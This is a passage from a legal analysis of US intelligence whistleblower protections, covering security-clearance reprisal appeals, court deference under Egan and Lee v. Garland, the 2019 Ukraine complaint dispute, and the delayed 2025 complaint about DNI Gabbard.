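Revoking the directive would also leave members of the armed forces worse off. Their protection against retaliatory clearance decisions rests on the DNI's rules, which implement the directive. A DNI could keep those rules after a revocation, but section 3341(j) does not clearly require this for service members.

### Ruth loses her clearance

Ruth, the hypothetical NSA analyst, has told the ICIG that her managers kept collecting Americans' messages after their authority expired. Suppose the NSA suspends her clearance three weeks later. Its security office says it is looking into a report that she took work notes home.

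Ruth cannot appeal yet, because the U.S. Code's *Security clearances* gives employees no appeal against an investigative suspension that lasts a year or less. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. Ruth can still file a reprisal complaint with the NSA's IG, who can start gathering evidence, but she cannot force a decision on the clearance.

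Her pay is uncertain. Congress called for procedures that let people in her position keep their "government employment status" while they challenge a clearance decision, but only "to the extent practicable", and an employee can keep that status without drawing a salary. The provision also may not help her during the first year, when she has no appeal pending. The NSA might move her to unclassified work, if it has any, or send her home. If it suspends her from her job without pay, that is a personnel action, which she can challenge in a separate claim under section 3234. A contractor in the same position has no government employment status to keep.

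Eleven months later the NSA revokes Ruth's clearance. She has 90 days to appeal within the agency, or longer if she shows good reason for missing the deadline. An IG must gather the facts and report to the agency head, normally within 180 days, and should let her present evidence and witnesses where possible.

She must show that she made a lawful disclosure to a permitted recipient, that she reasonably believed it revealed wrongdoing, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the revocation. The last test is fairly easy to meet, because her complaint need only have been one of the reasons, not the main one. An email in which her manager, who knew about the complaint, asks the security office to "take another look at Ruth" would probably be enough.

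The NSA can still win if it shows by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have revoked her clearance anyway. It points to the notes, and Ruth answers that a colleague took similar notes home and got a warning. That comparison could decide an ordinary employment case, but here the statute requires "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the particular threat to national security. The NSA can say that Ruth's lapse was more dangerous because she worked on a more sensitive program than her colleague.

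Ruth's best argument is that the deference covers only how serious the threat was, while her appeal depends on what the NSA would have done about that threat if she had kept quiet. An agency that had known about the notes for a year and acted only after her complaint would have trouble showing that it would have acted anyway, however much deference it received. But the NSA decides the appeal, so it judges whether its own evidence is sufficient while deferring to its own view of the danger.

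If the agency finds in her favor, it must restore her as nearly as practicable to her old position, and may add back pay and damages of up to $300,000. If it finds against her, she has 60 days to appeal to the DNI. That appeal ends in an order, whereas a panel can only recommend, and the DNI must notify the intelligence committees of the outcome. But the statute sets no deadline for the decision, and a whistleblower who had accused the DNI would be appealing to that same official.

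Ruth can also ask the ICIG for a panel. If her suspension lasted a full year and every later stage ran to its normal limit, she would wait 365 days for the revocation, 180 for the fact-finding, 270 for the panel and 90 for an answer from the head of the NSA, which may still be no. The total of 905 days, or about two and a half years, excludes the time the NSA takes to decide after the fact-finding and the time the ICIG takes to decide whether to convene a panel. Neither has a fixed limit.

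### Why courts stay out

Ruth cannot take this refusal to court. Section 3341(j) does not permit judicial review of actions the agency or the DNI takes under it, and it gives her no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision. The directive, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right, and section 3234 does not itself authorize a lawsuit.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988) underlies these provisions. The Navy had denied a security clearance to a civilian employee with past criminal convictions, then removed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Court held that the Board had no authority to examine the reasons for the clearance decision. The Board could check only whether the Navy had denied the clearance and followed the proper steps in removing him.

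Singh argues in *National Security or Nothing to See?* that *Egan*, which concerned the powers of an administrative board, never prevented courts from asking whether an agency had an unconstitutional motive. The Supreme Court's decision in *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, supports her. The CIA had dismissed an employee with excellent reviews after he disclosed that he was gay, and the Court allowed his constitutional claims to proceed because Congress had not clearly barred them. But most lower courts have read *Egan* as barring them from reviewing clearance decisions at all.

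In October 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington applied that reading to constitutional claims. Jason Lee had held a Top Secret clearance at the FBI for ten years and had been a confidential source exposing the Bureau's use of polygraphs. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that he lost his clearance after failing a polygraph and that the FBI fired him because his position required a clearance. Lee alleged retaliation and racial discrimination. The court ruled in *Lee v. Garland* that judges could not hear even his constitutional claims, because the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the political branches, and it did not decide whether his allegations were true.

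One argument for this result is that an agency granting a clearance is predicting how a person will behave, often on evidence that would not prove anything in court. Unexplained foreign travel and new debt do not show that someone is a spy, but an agency may reasonably refuse to risk its sources by trusting him. A judge used to requiring proof might order the agency to trust him anyway. The evidence may also be secret, and the court in *Lee* found it hard to imagine a field in which judges have less competence. Employees who know they are under investigation might also file a complaint to protect themselves.

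The reply is that a judge in a reprisal case would decide whether the NSA punished Ruth for her complaint, not whether she is trustworthy, and judges regularly decide what motivated an employer. Gilchrist (2017) argues in a law review article that most clearance disputes of this kind are ordinary discrimination and retaliation claims and have little in common with battlefield decisions. Singh adds that courts already have ways to protect secrets, including limits on what each side must hand over and the government's privilege to withhold state secrets.

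The reply is persuasive where the evidence of motive is plain, as with the email from Ruth's manager. It is weaker where the agency has a genuine security concern as well as a grudge. To decide whether the NSA would have revoked her clearance anyway, a judge has to form some view of how serious the notes were, and *Egan* leaves that assessment to the agency. A court could avoid much of this difficulty by ruling only on whether the complaint contributed to the revocation, then sending the case back to officials who had no part in that decision. The agency would still make the final decision on whom to trust, and Ruth would get one finding from outside the executive branch. Justice White, dissenting in *Egan*, proposed a milder safeguard, under which an agency that feared outside review could exclude it but would then have to give the employee an internal hearing on the reasons for the dismissal.

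One court has read *Lee* narrowly, but not in a way that would help people like Ruth. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at the law firm Perkins Coie. Federal judge Beryl Howell held that *Lee* covers judgments about a particular person, not a publicly announced policy against a whole group. The government appealed that July. Singh observes that the distinction gives an administration an incentive to target people one at a time, which is how an agency would normally retaliate against a whistleblower.

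## The 2019 Ukraine complaint: who decides what is urgent

The 1998 Act required officials to send urgent concerns to Congress but did not clearly specify who decides whether a complaint qualifies. For years this ambiguity hardly mattered, because DNIs had complaints sent to the intelligence committees even when the ICIG had found they fell outside the definition. In 2019, an acting DNI held back a complaint about President Trump that the ICIG had found both credible and urgent.

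### From the call to the release

On July 25, 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An intelligence employee who was not on the call heard about it from White House officials. On August 12 the employee filed a complaint with the ICIG, Michael Atkinson, addressed to the chairmen of both intelligence committees. The employee alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. The employee also reported that Trump had suspended all security assistance to Ukraine, and that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system reserved for highly classified intelligence programs.

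Atkinson took the full 14 days the statute allowed. On August 26, he told the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). Maguire then had until September 2 to forward it.

Maguire first asked the White House Counsel's Office whether the call was subject to executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress and the courts. According to DeVine's account of Maguire's later testimony, the office said the privilege covered much of the complaint, and Maguire concluded he could not forward it within the seven days. The employee had accused the President, whose lawyers were now advising Maguire, and had also accused White House lawyers of restricting access to the record of the call.

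Maguire's general counsel asked OLC whether the statute required Maguire to forward the complaint at all. On September 3, OLC concluded in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the statute did not.

Congress learned of the complaint on September 9, when the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote to the House committee that he had found it urgent and credible and that Maguire had not forwarded it. He did not say what it was about. The committee's chairman, Schiff (2019), told Maguire the next day that the Act required him to forward it. On September 13, Maguire's general counsel replied to the committees that no statute required this.

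On September 17, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) reported an impasse in a second letter. Maguire had not authorized him to reveal even the general subject of the complaint and seemed to have no intention of giving the employee security guidance for approaching the committees. Schiff published both letters on September 19, by which time the Washington Post had reported that the complaint involved a "promise" to a foreign leader, according to PBS's *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern* (2019). The White House then released a record of the call, and on September 25 Maguire sent the complaint to Congress, 23 days after the deadline. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him early in 2020.

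The gap in the 1998 procedure affected the employee because Atkinson had endorsed the complaint and passed it on accurately. Under the procedure's wording, the employee would have had a clearer right to approach Congress if Atkinson had found the complaint not credible.

### Was the call an intelligence matter?

Atkinson and OLC disagreed about whether the complaint fitted the definition of an urgent concern, which was narrower in 2019 than it is now.

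| What the 2019 definition required | Atkinson's argument | OLC's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A serious problem, abuse or violation of law | Federal law bans soliciting foreign help for a campaign, and a senior official who did so would create a counterintelligence risk if foreign spies knew of it | Took no view on whether Trump broke the law |
| A link to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" | Intelligence agencies have a duty to protect against foreign intelligence activities directed at the United States, including interference in elections | An intelligence activity is work that the IC carries out, and a diplomatic call is not |
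| An activity within the DNI's "responsibility and authority" | Trump's own 2018 order told the DNI to assess foreign interference after each election, and DNI Dan Coats announced a new election threats post six days before the call | The President is not a member of the IC, and the DNI works under the President's direction |
| Classified information | The complaint's appendix appeared to contain it | Did not dispute this |

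OLC's point that the President is not a member of the IC does not by itself settle whether the complaint raised an urgent concern, because the definition of that term describes a kind of problem and does not specify who must have caused it. OLC itself accepted that an outsider could cause an urgent concern, for instance by conspiring with an intelligence officer or defrauding an intelligence agency.

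Its point about the call also doesn't quite address Atkinson's argument. He thought the call was a serious problem relating to the IC's work against election interference, and he did not claim that the call was itself an intelligence activity. His view has some merit, because a President who invites a foreign government to interfere in an election is also in charge of the people whose job is to detect that interference.

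OLC's best answer is that Atkinson's reading would cover too much. Intelligence agencies watch every serious foreign threat, so if a threat "relates to" their operations merely because they watch it, any report of foreign hacking could become an urgent concern. OLC argued that the ICIG's job is to "watch the watchers", so the ICIG may ask whether the DNI is handling election interference properly but may not investigate the interference itself. OLC cited *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2001), in which a federal appeals court held that the Transportation Department's IG had exceeded his authority by joining a routine agency investigation.

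On this question OLC had the stronger argument, at least against the case Atkinson made. He showed that election interference was an important part of the DNI's work, but did not identify anything wrong with how the IC did that work. In a footnote he suggested that the suspension of aid to Ukraine might affect the DNI's control of the intelligence budget, but did not explain how.

On October 22, 2019, the inspectors general of other agencies wrote to OLC in support of Atkinson through their joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. According to Law & Crime, a legal news site, they found his reasons "compelling". They also saw a second argument for his position in the allegation about the computer system. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, they argued that the DNI has jurisdiction over the handling of classified information, so the misuse of an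 intelligence system could be an urgent concern in its own right.

This ground fits the definition's wording better, since it at least concerns an intelligence system. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied on October 25 that Atkinson had not relied on the allegation or found it credible, and that nobody had identified a rule against using the system this way. It also cited Maguire's testimony that the matter was outside his authority. That testimony deserves some caution because he was defending his own decision not to forward the complaint. But the National Security Council, a White House body, ran the system, so the inspectors general still had to show why the DNI was responsible for it.

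OLC said that credible allegations of crime outside the IC should go to the Justice Department, and noted that the department's Criminal Division had already received this one. DeVine records that the division ended its inquiry that September after finding no campaign finance violation. The department was a poor alternative to Congress because its head, Attorney General William Barr, was named in the allegation. According to OLC's own summary, the employee had heard that Trump wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet Barr.

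### Who was entitled to decide?

Even if OLC was right about the call, that alone did not allow Maguire to withhold the complaint. Under the statute, the DNI "shall" forward what the ICIG sends, with no separate step for deciding whether the ICIG was right to call it urgent.

OLC replied that the statute let the ICIG decide only whether a complaint was credible. In OLC's view, no official had final authority to decide whether a complaint was urgent, so each official who handled one had to check that the law applied to it. OLC concluded that a complaint that was credible but not urgent did not trigger the procedure, and that the DNI had no duty to forward it.

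OLC's reading gave the DNI a veto over what Congress could learn, even when the DNI or the President had reason to want the complaint kept quiet. Officials should normally check that a statute applies before acting under it, but here that check restored something like the "holdback" power that the House Intelligence Committee had removed from the 1998 bill, for any complaint the DNI judged not to be urgent. The inspectors general objected that OLC had "effectively overruled" Atkinson, and Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) reported their view that this undermined the ICIG's independence.

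Atkinson went further in a footnote to his August letter to Maguire, arguing that the DNI would have had to forward the complaint even if the ICIG had found it neither urgent nor credible. On that reading, officials can dispute a complaint's urgency in the comments they attach, but Congress still receives it.

Past practice gives this reading some support. In his first letter to the House committee, Atkinson said that the committees had received every earlier complaint that the ICIG had found not to be urgent. But he also said that this happened because the DNI "provided direction" to send them. OLC could answer that giving such a direction is a choice, and that Maguire chose differently. The practice shows that DNIs usually forwarded complaints, but it doesn't quite show that they had to.

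Atkinson followed the decision, telling the committee that he considered himself bound by it although he disagreed. He could still use his duty to report unresolved differences with the DNI. Without that duty, the committees might not have known there was a complaint to ask for.

Atkinson also worried that if the complaint had never been an urgent concern, an employee who had used the procedure in good faith might have lost its protection against reprisal. Maguire had personally promised to protect the employee, but Atkinson pointed out that a personal assurance is not legally enforceable. OLC answered that its opinion did not affect the bans on reprisal, and cited section 3234, which protects an intelligence employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the ICIG whether or not it is an urgent concern. This was a good answer for the report to Atkinson, but not for the employee's next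 step, because without the DNI's guidance there was still no clearly lawful way to take classified details to the committees.

### What Congress changed and what it left alone

Congress settled the question of who decides in March 2022, when the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2022 gave the IG who receives a complaint "sole authority" to determine whether it is an urgent concern. POGO had called for this change after the OLC opinion. The change addresses OLC's argument that the statute did not expressly give either official a controlling say.

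That December, the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023 changed the definition. An urgent concern handled by the ICIG no longer has to fall within the DNI's responsibility and authority or involve classified information.

DeVine goes too far in thinking that this lets staff report on activities important to national security generally, because the problem must still relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. OLC's argument that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity is therefore still a possible reading of the definition, but OLC can no longer impose it on an inspector general. If the same complaint arrived today, an ICIG who agreed with Atkinson could call it urgent, and the DNI would have to treat it that way. But an ICIG who agreed with OLC, or who feared the President, could rule that it was not urgent, and no one else in the executive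 branch could correct the ruling.

Neither law dealt with executive privilege. In 2019 OLC did not need to decide whether the Constitution limits what Congress can demand, but it repeated its earlier doubts in a footnote and added that Presidents had often refused to give Congress diplomatic communications. If both amendments had been in force in 2019, they would have removed OLC's grounds for letting Maguire withhold the complaint, but he would still have had the advice from the White House Counsel's Office. Even Atkinson made an exception for privilege, suggesting that there might be a "gap in the law" if a DNI could withhold a complaint for reasons other than a classification review or "appropriate privileges".

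Congress also created no way to force a DNI to forward a complaint. In 2019 the complaint came out because Atkinson told the committees that it existed, Schiff made the dispute public, and Trump decided to release the documents. OLC later described this as an "accommodation process" that had worked. It did work, but Trump's opponents controlled the House and had strong reasons to press him. If the President's party had controlled both committees, Atkinson's letters might have led to nothing.

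### Keeping the complainant's name secret

The employee asked Atkinson not to disclose their identity, and the law required him to comply. An ICIG may reveal a complainant's name without consent only if the disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation or is made to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute.

DeVine notes that this duty binds only inspectors general. It does not stop a journalist or a member of Congress from publishing a name, and nothing in its text restrains the DNI or the President. Other laws fill some of the gap:

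- The statute that binds the ICIG also keeps the name out of documents released under the Freedom of Information Act.
- The Privacy Act limits what agencies may disclose from records about a person, but it has several exceptions, including one for disclosures to Congress.
- A separate law protects the identities of undercover intelligence officers, which helps a complainant only if they happen to be one.

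During the impeachment, some news sites published a name alleged to be the complainant's, and Trump shared a post that contained it. At the Senate trial, Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read a question from Senator Rand Paul that included the name. The government has never confirmed who the complainant was, as Colorado Politics noted in *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026).

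The government has, however, published a good deal about the complainant. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (April 2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the complainant as a former CIA employee and registered Democrat who had traveled to Ukraine with Biden and had a superior on the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts. It gave no name, but former colleagues could probably identify the person from those details. The confidentiality rule would have barred an ICIG from identifying the complainant this way, but it does not mention the DNI, who had the same file.

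POGO has proposed making it a prohibited personnel practice to knowingly reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, and letting the whistleblower sue. This would give exposed whistleblowers a remedy that current law does not clearly provide. It would do little about a member of Congress who reveals a name in debate, because the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say there.

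### Atkinson's removal

Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. In a statement afterwards, Atkinson said he had "faithfully discharged" his duties. Barr defended the firing. The chairs of the House Intelligence and Judiciary Committees accused Barr of misrepresenting OLC's opinion and falsely portraying Atkinson as insubordinate. They wrote that Trump had fired Atkinson "simply for doing his job and following the law".

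Atkinson's letters make the charge of insubordination hard to sustain. He did not send the complaint to Congress or reveal its subject, and OLC wrote in October 2019 that Maguire, after consulting the office, had supported Atkinson's notice to the committees. But the law gave Atkinson little protection. A President must give the intelligence committees reasons for removing an ICIG, but they do not have to be good reasons. The 2022 amendment made the ICIG's judgment of urgency final without making the ICIG harder to fire.

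### The documents released in 2026

On March 24, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee voted to release two transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony from 2019. DNI Tulsi Gabbard published them on April 13 with notes from his inquiry, and said they exposed a conspiracy to impeach Trump. Her office made several charges of varying strength.

The first criticism is that Atkinson relied on second-hand and biased evidence. He interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant, and two character references who had no direct knowledge of the call. The friend, called Witness 2 in the documents, had helped write the 2017 intelligence assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win. Gabbard regards that assessment as a hoax.

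Much of this was known in 2019. In his August letter, Atkinson told Maguire, the acting DNI, that the complainant had not witnessed the call and that there were "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in favor of a rival candidate. The same letter found the complaint credible, so Atkinson can hardly have hidden the possible bias from Maguire. He testified that he had never considered the complainant politically biased, which is hard to reconcile with the letter. Colorado Politics reported his explanation that the complainant's supervisors considered the person credible and unbiased.

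The notes on Witness 2 are more damaging. Atkinson had told Maguire that other information supported the claim that Trump pressured Zelensky, and he testified that some of it came from a witness who had reviewed official records of the call. But according to Gabbard's office, Witness 2 said that the transcript alone would not have led them to the complainant's conclusion, and that they had to "read between the lines". The support for the complainant's view of Trump's motives was therefore weaker than Atkinson's letter suggested. The record that the White House released still confirmed the basic fact that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into the Bidens.

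The transcripts also show that the complainant had contacted the House committee's Democratic staff before filing. The ICIG's form asked whether the complainant had reported the matter elsewhere, and the complainant left the box for the intelligence committees unchecked. Investigators also asked who else knew, but did not learn of the contact until October. This omission is the strongest of Gabbard's charges, because it left Atkinson with an incomplete picture during the 14 days. He might reasonably have looked harder at the complainant's motives if he had known, but the omission does not make the allegations about the call less accurate.

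Another criticism is that Atkinson did not request the record of the call during his preliminary review. He had acknowledged this to Maguire, explaining that he did not need the record to judge whether the complaint appeared credible. He also expected long negotiations over access, which he was unlikely to finish in the time he had left. He requested the records from the White House on the day he sent Maguire the complaint. Gabbard's office quoted Atkinson's statement that he had not determined whether the alleged actions took place, but the law requires an IG to determine only whether a complaint appears credible, as Fox News pointed out in *Gabbard claims ‘coordinated effort’ by intelligence community to advance narrative*.

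Gabbard's office also wrongly says that Atkinson ignored OLC's guidance and sent the complaint to Congress. In the September 9 letter that her office cites, Atkinson told the committee only that a complaint existed. Maguire sent the complaint itself on September 25. Her office also criticizes Atkinson for making a criminal referral to the Justice Department, although OLC had said that referring such allegations to the department was the appropriate course.

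The documents also show that Atkinson asked the IGs of the State, Justice and Defense Departments whether they could continue if someone stopped him. Gabbard treats this as part of the plot she alleges. The question was fairly natural, since the DNI has legal power to halt the ICIG's investigations, though a DNI might object that it was a way around a power Congress had granted.

*Do Declassified Memos Challenge Key 2019 Impeachment Testimony?* (2026), from the small fact-checking site Crosscheck, reached a similar overall view. It found that the records were real and revealed some previously undisclosed facts, but that those facts were peripheral to the impeachment charges.

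### Was first-hand knowledge ever required?

Gabbard's office repeats a charge from 2019 that Atkinson's staff changed the complaint form around the time of the call so that it no longer required first-hand knowledge. House Republican leaders McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) had already attacked the complaint as a collection of press reports and speculation.

The statute has never required first-hand knowledge. It lets an employee report "a complaint or information", and the ICIG determines whether the report appears credible. A second-hand report can pass that test if the sources were well placed or other evidence supports it. The reprisal laws likewise require only a reasonable belief. A first-hand rule would also make little sense in secret work, where an employee may learn of an abuse from a colleague who witnessed it and is afraid to report it.

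But the critics could point to a background sheet that the ICIG's office had given complainants, which had a section headed "First-Hand Information Required". Three Republican senators, Johnson, Grassley and Lee, asked whether the office still gave out the sheet after the August 2019 revision of the form. They also quoted the office's statement that, since Atkinson took over, it had not rejected any filing because the complainant lacked first-hand knowledge. The sheet therefore misdescribed both the law and the office's practice under Atkinson. It may still have deterred employees with good second-hand evidence from filing.

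### The criminal referrals

Two days after publishing the documents, Gabbard's office confirmed that she had asked the Justice Department to investigate both the complainant and Atkinson, CBS News reported in *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. CBS found no direct evidence of a crime in the documents. When asked which laws the complainant and Atkinson might have broken, Gabbard said she was leaving that to the department's lawyers, according to Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas (2026), in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*. Gabbard was the subject of a whistleblower complaint at the time. On November 18, 2026, Crosscheck still listed the department's response as an open question.

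Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would deter future whistleblowers, and he suspected that deterrence was its purpose. Using the procedure does not entitle anyone to mislead an inspector general, as Gabbard's defenders could point out, and the unchecked box is a fair subject for questions. But the referral names no offense, so other employees cannot tell from it which conduct to avoid, and it is likely to discourage honest complainants too.

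The reprisal laws may not protect the complainant. Section 3234 covers personnel actions and section 3341(j) covers security clearances, and a criminal referral is neither. The 2010 law that created the ICIG more broadly bans any "action constituting a reprisal" for a complaint to that office. But the ban applies to complaints about activities within the DNI's authorities and responsibilities, and OLC had concluded that the Ukraine complaint did not concern an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. Atkinson had asked about this risk in September 2019. OLC did not say how broadly the ban applied and instead pointed him to the other statutes.

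## The 2025 complaint about Director Gabbard: more than eight months to reach Congress

When Gabbard referred Atkinson and the Ukraine complainant to the Justice Department in April 2026, she had recently been the subject of a complaint herself. An intelligence employee completed it on May 21, 2025, and members of Congress first read it on February 2, 2026. Maguire had held back the Ukraine complaint by arguing that the law did not require him to forward it. In the 2025 case, the ICIG's office accepted from the start that the complainant could go to the intelligence committees directly, but the complainant first needed security guidance from Gabbard, which she did not provide for months.

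### What the complaint alleged

The complaint is still secret. Christopher Fox, who became ICIG in October 2025, summarized it in a letter to the committees on February 2, 2026. The complainant's lawyers quoted his summary in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). There were two allegations:

- The "distribution of a highly classified intelligence report was restricted for political purposes".
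- The general counsel's office of the intelligence agency responsible did not report a potential crime to the Justice Department, again for political purposes.

Fox did not name the agency in the second allegation, and news outlets interpreted it differently. Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* treated it as an accusation against Gabbard's own general counsel, while The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard’s Whistleblower Case Just Got a Whole Lot Worse for Her* treated it as an accusation against the inspector general. Fox's wording rules out the inspector general but does not establish that the accusation was against Gabbard's general counsel.

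Press reports add details that no official has confirmed on the record. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that the intelligence came from a call the NSA intercepted between two foreign nationals, who discussed a person close to Trump. An unnamed intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether it was gossip or deliberate misinformation. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said his client alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Gabbard then allegedly told the NSA to send the details only to her instead of circulating a report more widely. Other outlets reported that the call touched on Iran, and the Wall Street Journal identified the person discussed as Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

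Fox's office would neither confirm nor deny any of this. Nextgov/FCW could not verify the reports. Gabbard's office told the outlet that all her actions were within her legal authority (*Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*).

### Two findings within a week

The employee first approached the ICIG in mid-April 2025 with a one-page account. According to Whistleblower Aid, the employee left out compartmented information because they did not know who would read the account. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee supplied it by May 21. The ICIG counts the complaint's timeline from that date.

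On June 4, the 14th day, acting ICIG Tamara Johnson, a career official, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 6, her office told the employee that they could contact the committees after giving notice and obtaining Gabbard's directions. Her office therefore treated a complaint whose credibility was undecided like one the ICIG had not found credible. The employee gave notice that day, and Johnson's acting counsel immediately asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for those directions.

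On June 9 Johnson received new evidence and issued a supplement. She now found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. Fox later wrote, correctly, that the supplement had "no legal effect" on the employee's right to go to the committees. The ICIG's office closed the matter that month without investigating further or resolving the second allegation.

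The lawyers wrote that their client first learned of the June 9 finding from Fox's letter, almost eight months later. If so, the office probably broke its duty to tell a complainant about each action within three days. An employee deciding whether to pursue the complaint further would want to know that the ICIG had rejected half of it, although Johnson could say that the supplement did not change what the employee was entitled to do.

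The lawyers also pointed to Dennis Kirk, an adviser whom Gabbard placed inside the ICIG's office on May 9, 2025, while he still reported to her. Her press secretary said Kirk was there as part of a transition team and had found evidence of "intentional politicization" in the office. An opinion article in Salon (2026) called him a mole who told Gabbard about the complaint. The lawyers' chronology does not make that claim, and it contains no evidence that Kirk saw the complaint or influenced Johnson's findings. The arrangement was still a poor one, because employees who wanted to report the DNI had to do so in an office where one of the senior people answered to her.

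### 238 days without an answer

A DNI is well placed to say how secret material should reach the committees, but here the DNI was also the person accused. The statute has no conflict-of-interest rule for complaints about the DNI, so the request for instructions went to Gabbard's lawyers.

The dates below come from the lawyers' correspondence and from Fox's letter as reported in CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* and the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

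| Date | What happened | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2025 | The ICIG's acting counsel asks for guidance, and repeats the request at least monthly | 0 |
| September 17 | Gabbard's acting general counsel blames "complexity in the classification" | 103 |
| October 1 | A 43-day government shutdown begins | 117 |
| October 17 | Fox learns of the complaint, a day after his swearing-in | 133 |
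| November 21 | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard | 168 |
| December 1 | Gabbard's new general counsel, Jack Dever, is able to read the complaint | 178 |
| December 4 | Fox and Dever raise the guidance with Gabbard | 181 |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard approves delivery to a small group of lawmakers | 238 |
| February 2 | Fox carries the complaint to Congress by hand | 241 |

The complaint therefore reached Congress about eight and a half months after the employee completed it. In a February 24 letter to Gabbard, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, put the interval at "over nine months" (Warner and Himes, 2026). That is correct only if one counts to the date of their letter.

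### Were the reasons good enough?

Gabbard's defenders gave several reasons for the delay. Her press secretary at first denied any delay, but added that the number of classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult" (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). The denial is hard to reconcile with the letter Fox wrote the same day.

The strongest reason for the delay is the secrecy of the material. Fox wrote that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint, and that only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had needed delivery by hand. For months the ICIG's staff could not discuss the contents with Gabbard's lawyers because the lawyers lacked access to the compartment. But Fox also wrote that the agency that produced the report had longstanding guidance that would ordinarily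 restrict such intelligence to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. Gabbard's office could have adapted that guidance in June 2025 without first settling whether the allegations had merit. Once Fox had approval, he began showing lawmakers the complaint within three days.

The shutdown accounts for 43 of the 238 days, and it began when the request was already almost four months old. Staff changes probably slowed the process in October and November, as Fox and Dever both had to settle in and get access, but they do not explain the delay over the summer, before either man arrived.

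According to Fox, Gabbard said at the December meeting that her previous acting general counsel had never told her she owed the complainant guidance. In a February social media post, she added that she had known of the complaint in June but thought it had ended when Johnson found it not credible. These statements are consistent, and if they are true, her lawyers were mainly at fault for the delay before December, but they don't explain the 57 days that followed. Gabbard wrote that she took "immediate action" once she knew, but Dever told Fox on December 4 that the guidance would have to wait while the White House Counsel's Office considered a claim of executive privilege.

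The ICIG's office could also have done more. In 2019, two weeks after sending Maguire the complaint, Atkinson told the committees about their dispute, under his duty to report differences he could not resolve with the DNI. Accounts of Fox's letter describe monthly reminders to Gabbard's lawyers in 2025 but mention no such report to the committees. Warner spoke of "six months of negotiation" in the Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026), so some lawmakers did find out. If six months is right, the Gang of Eight knew about the complaint by about August 2025 and still could not get it.

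Whistleblower Aid concluded that Gabbard was deliberately obstructing its client. The evidence does not establish this for the period before December, because neglect by her staff would explain that silence equally well. Either way, the complainant could ask again, but the law set no date after which they could go to Congress without an answer.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would set such a date, seven days after the DNI receives the employee's statement. Under that rule, this complainant might have gone to the committees in mid-June 2025. Gabbard's explanation shows how a DNI could still resist, by saying the statement had reached her lawyers but not her. The natural reading is that delivery to the general counsel counts as delivery to the DNI, and Congress could easily say so in the bill.

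### The warning to the complainant's lawyer

Gabbard's January 30 guidance told Fox how to show the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who could read it but had to return it and could not take notes. Bakaj, a former CIA officer who had also represented the Ukraine complainant, wrote to Gabbard on February 3 that his side had received "zero guidance". He said in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) that if he received none by February 6, he would give the committees an unclassified briefing on Gabbard's conduct and the intelligence concerns behind the complaint. He added that he was eligible for Top Secret information and asked for access to the material.

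Dever's reply arrived on February 9. He warned that the complaint's secrecy increased the risk that Bakaj or his client would break the law, "inadvertently or otherwise", by revealing classified information. He also noted that they could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press. Bakaj then wrote to the leaders of both committees, asking them to help him get an answer from Gabbard.

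Dever had some grounds for the warning. The direct route is lawful only if the employee follows the DNI's directions, and a briefing about a report this secret could easily go wrong, even with a careful lawyer. But Dever worked for the DNI, who could have removed most of the risk by giving those directions. He defended the lack of directions with four arguments, which Whistleblower Aid quoted and answered two days later.

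His first argument was that the law sets no timetable for guidance. The text indeed sets none, but the lawyers replied that Congress could hardly have intended an open-ended wait.

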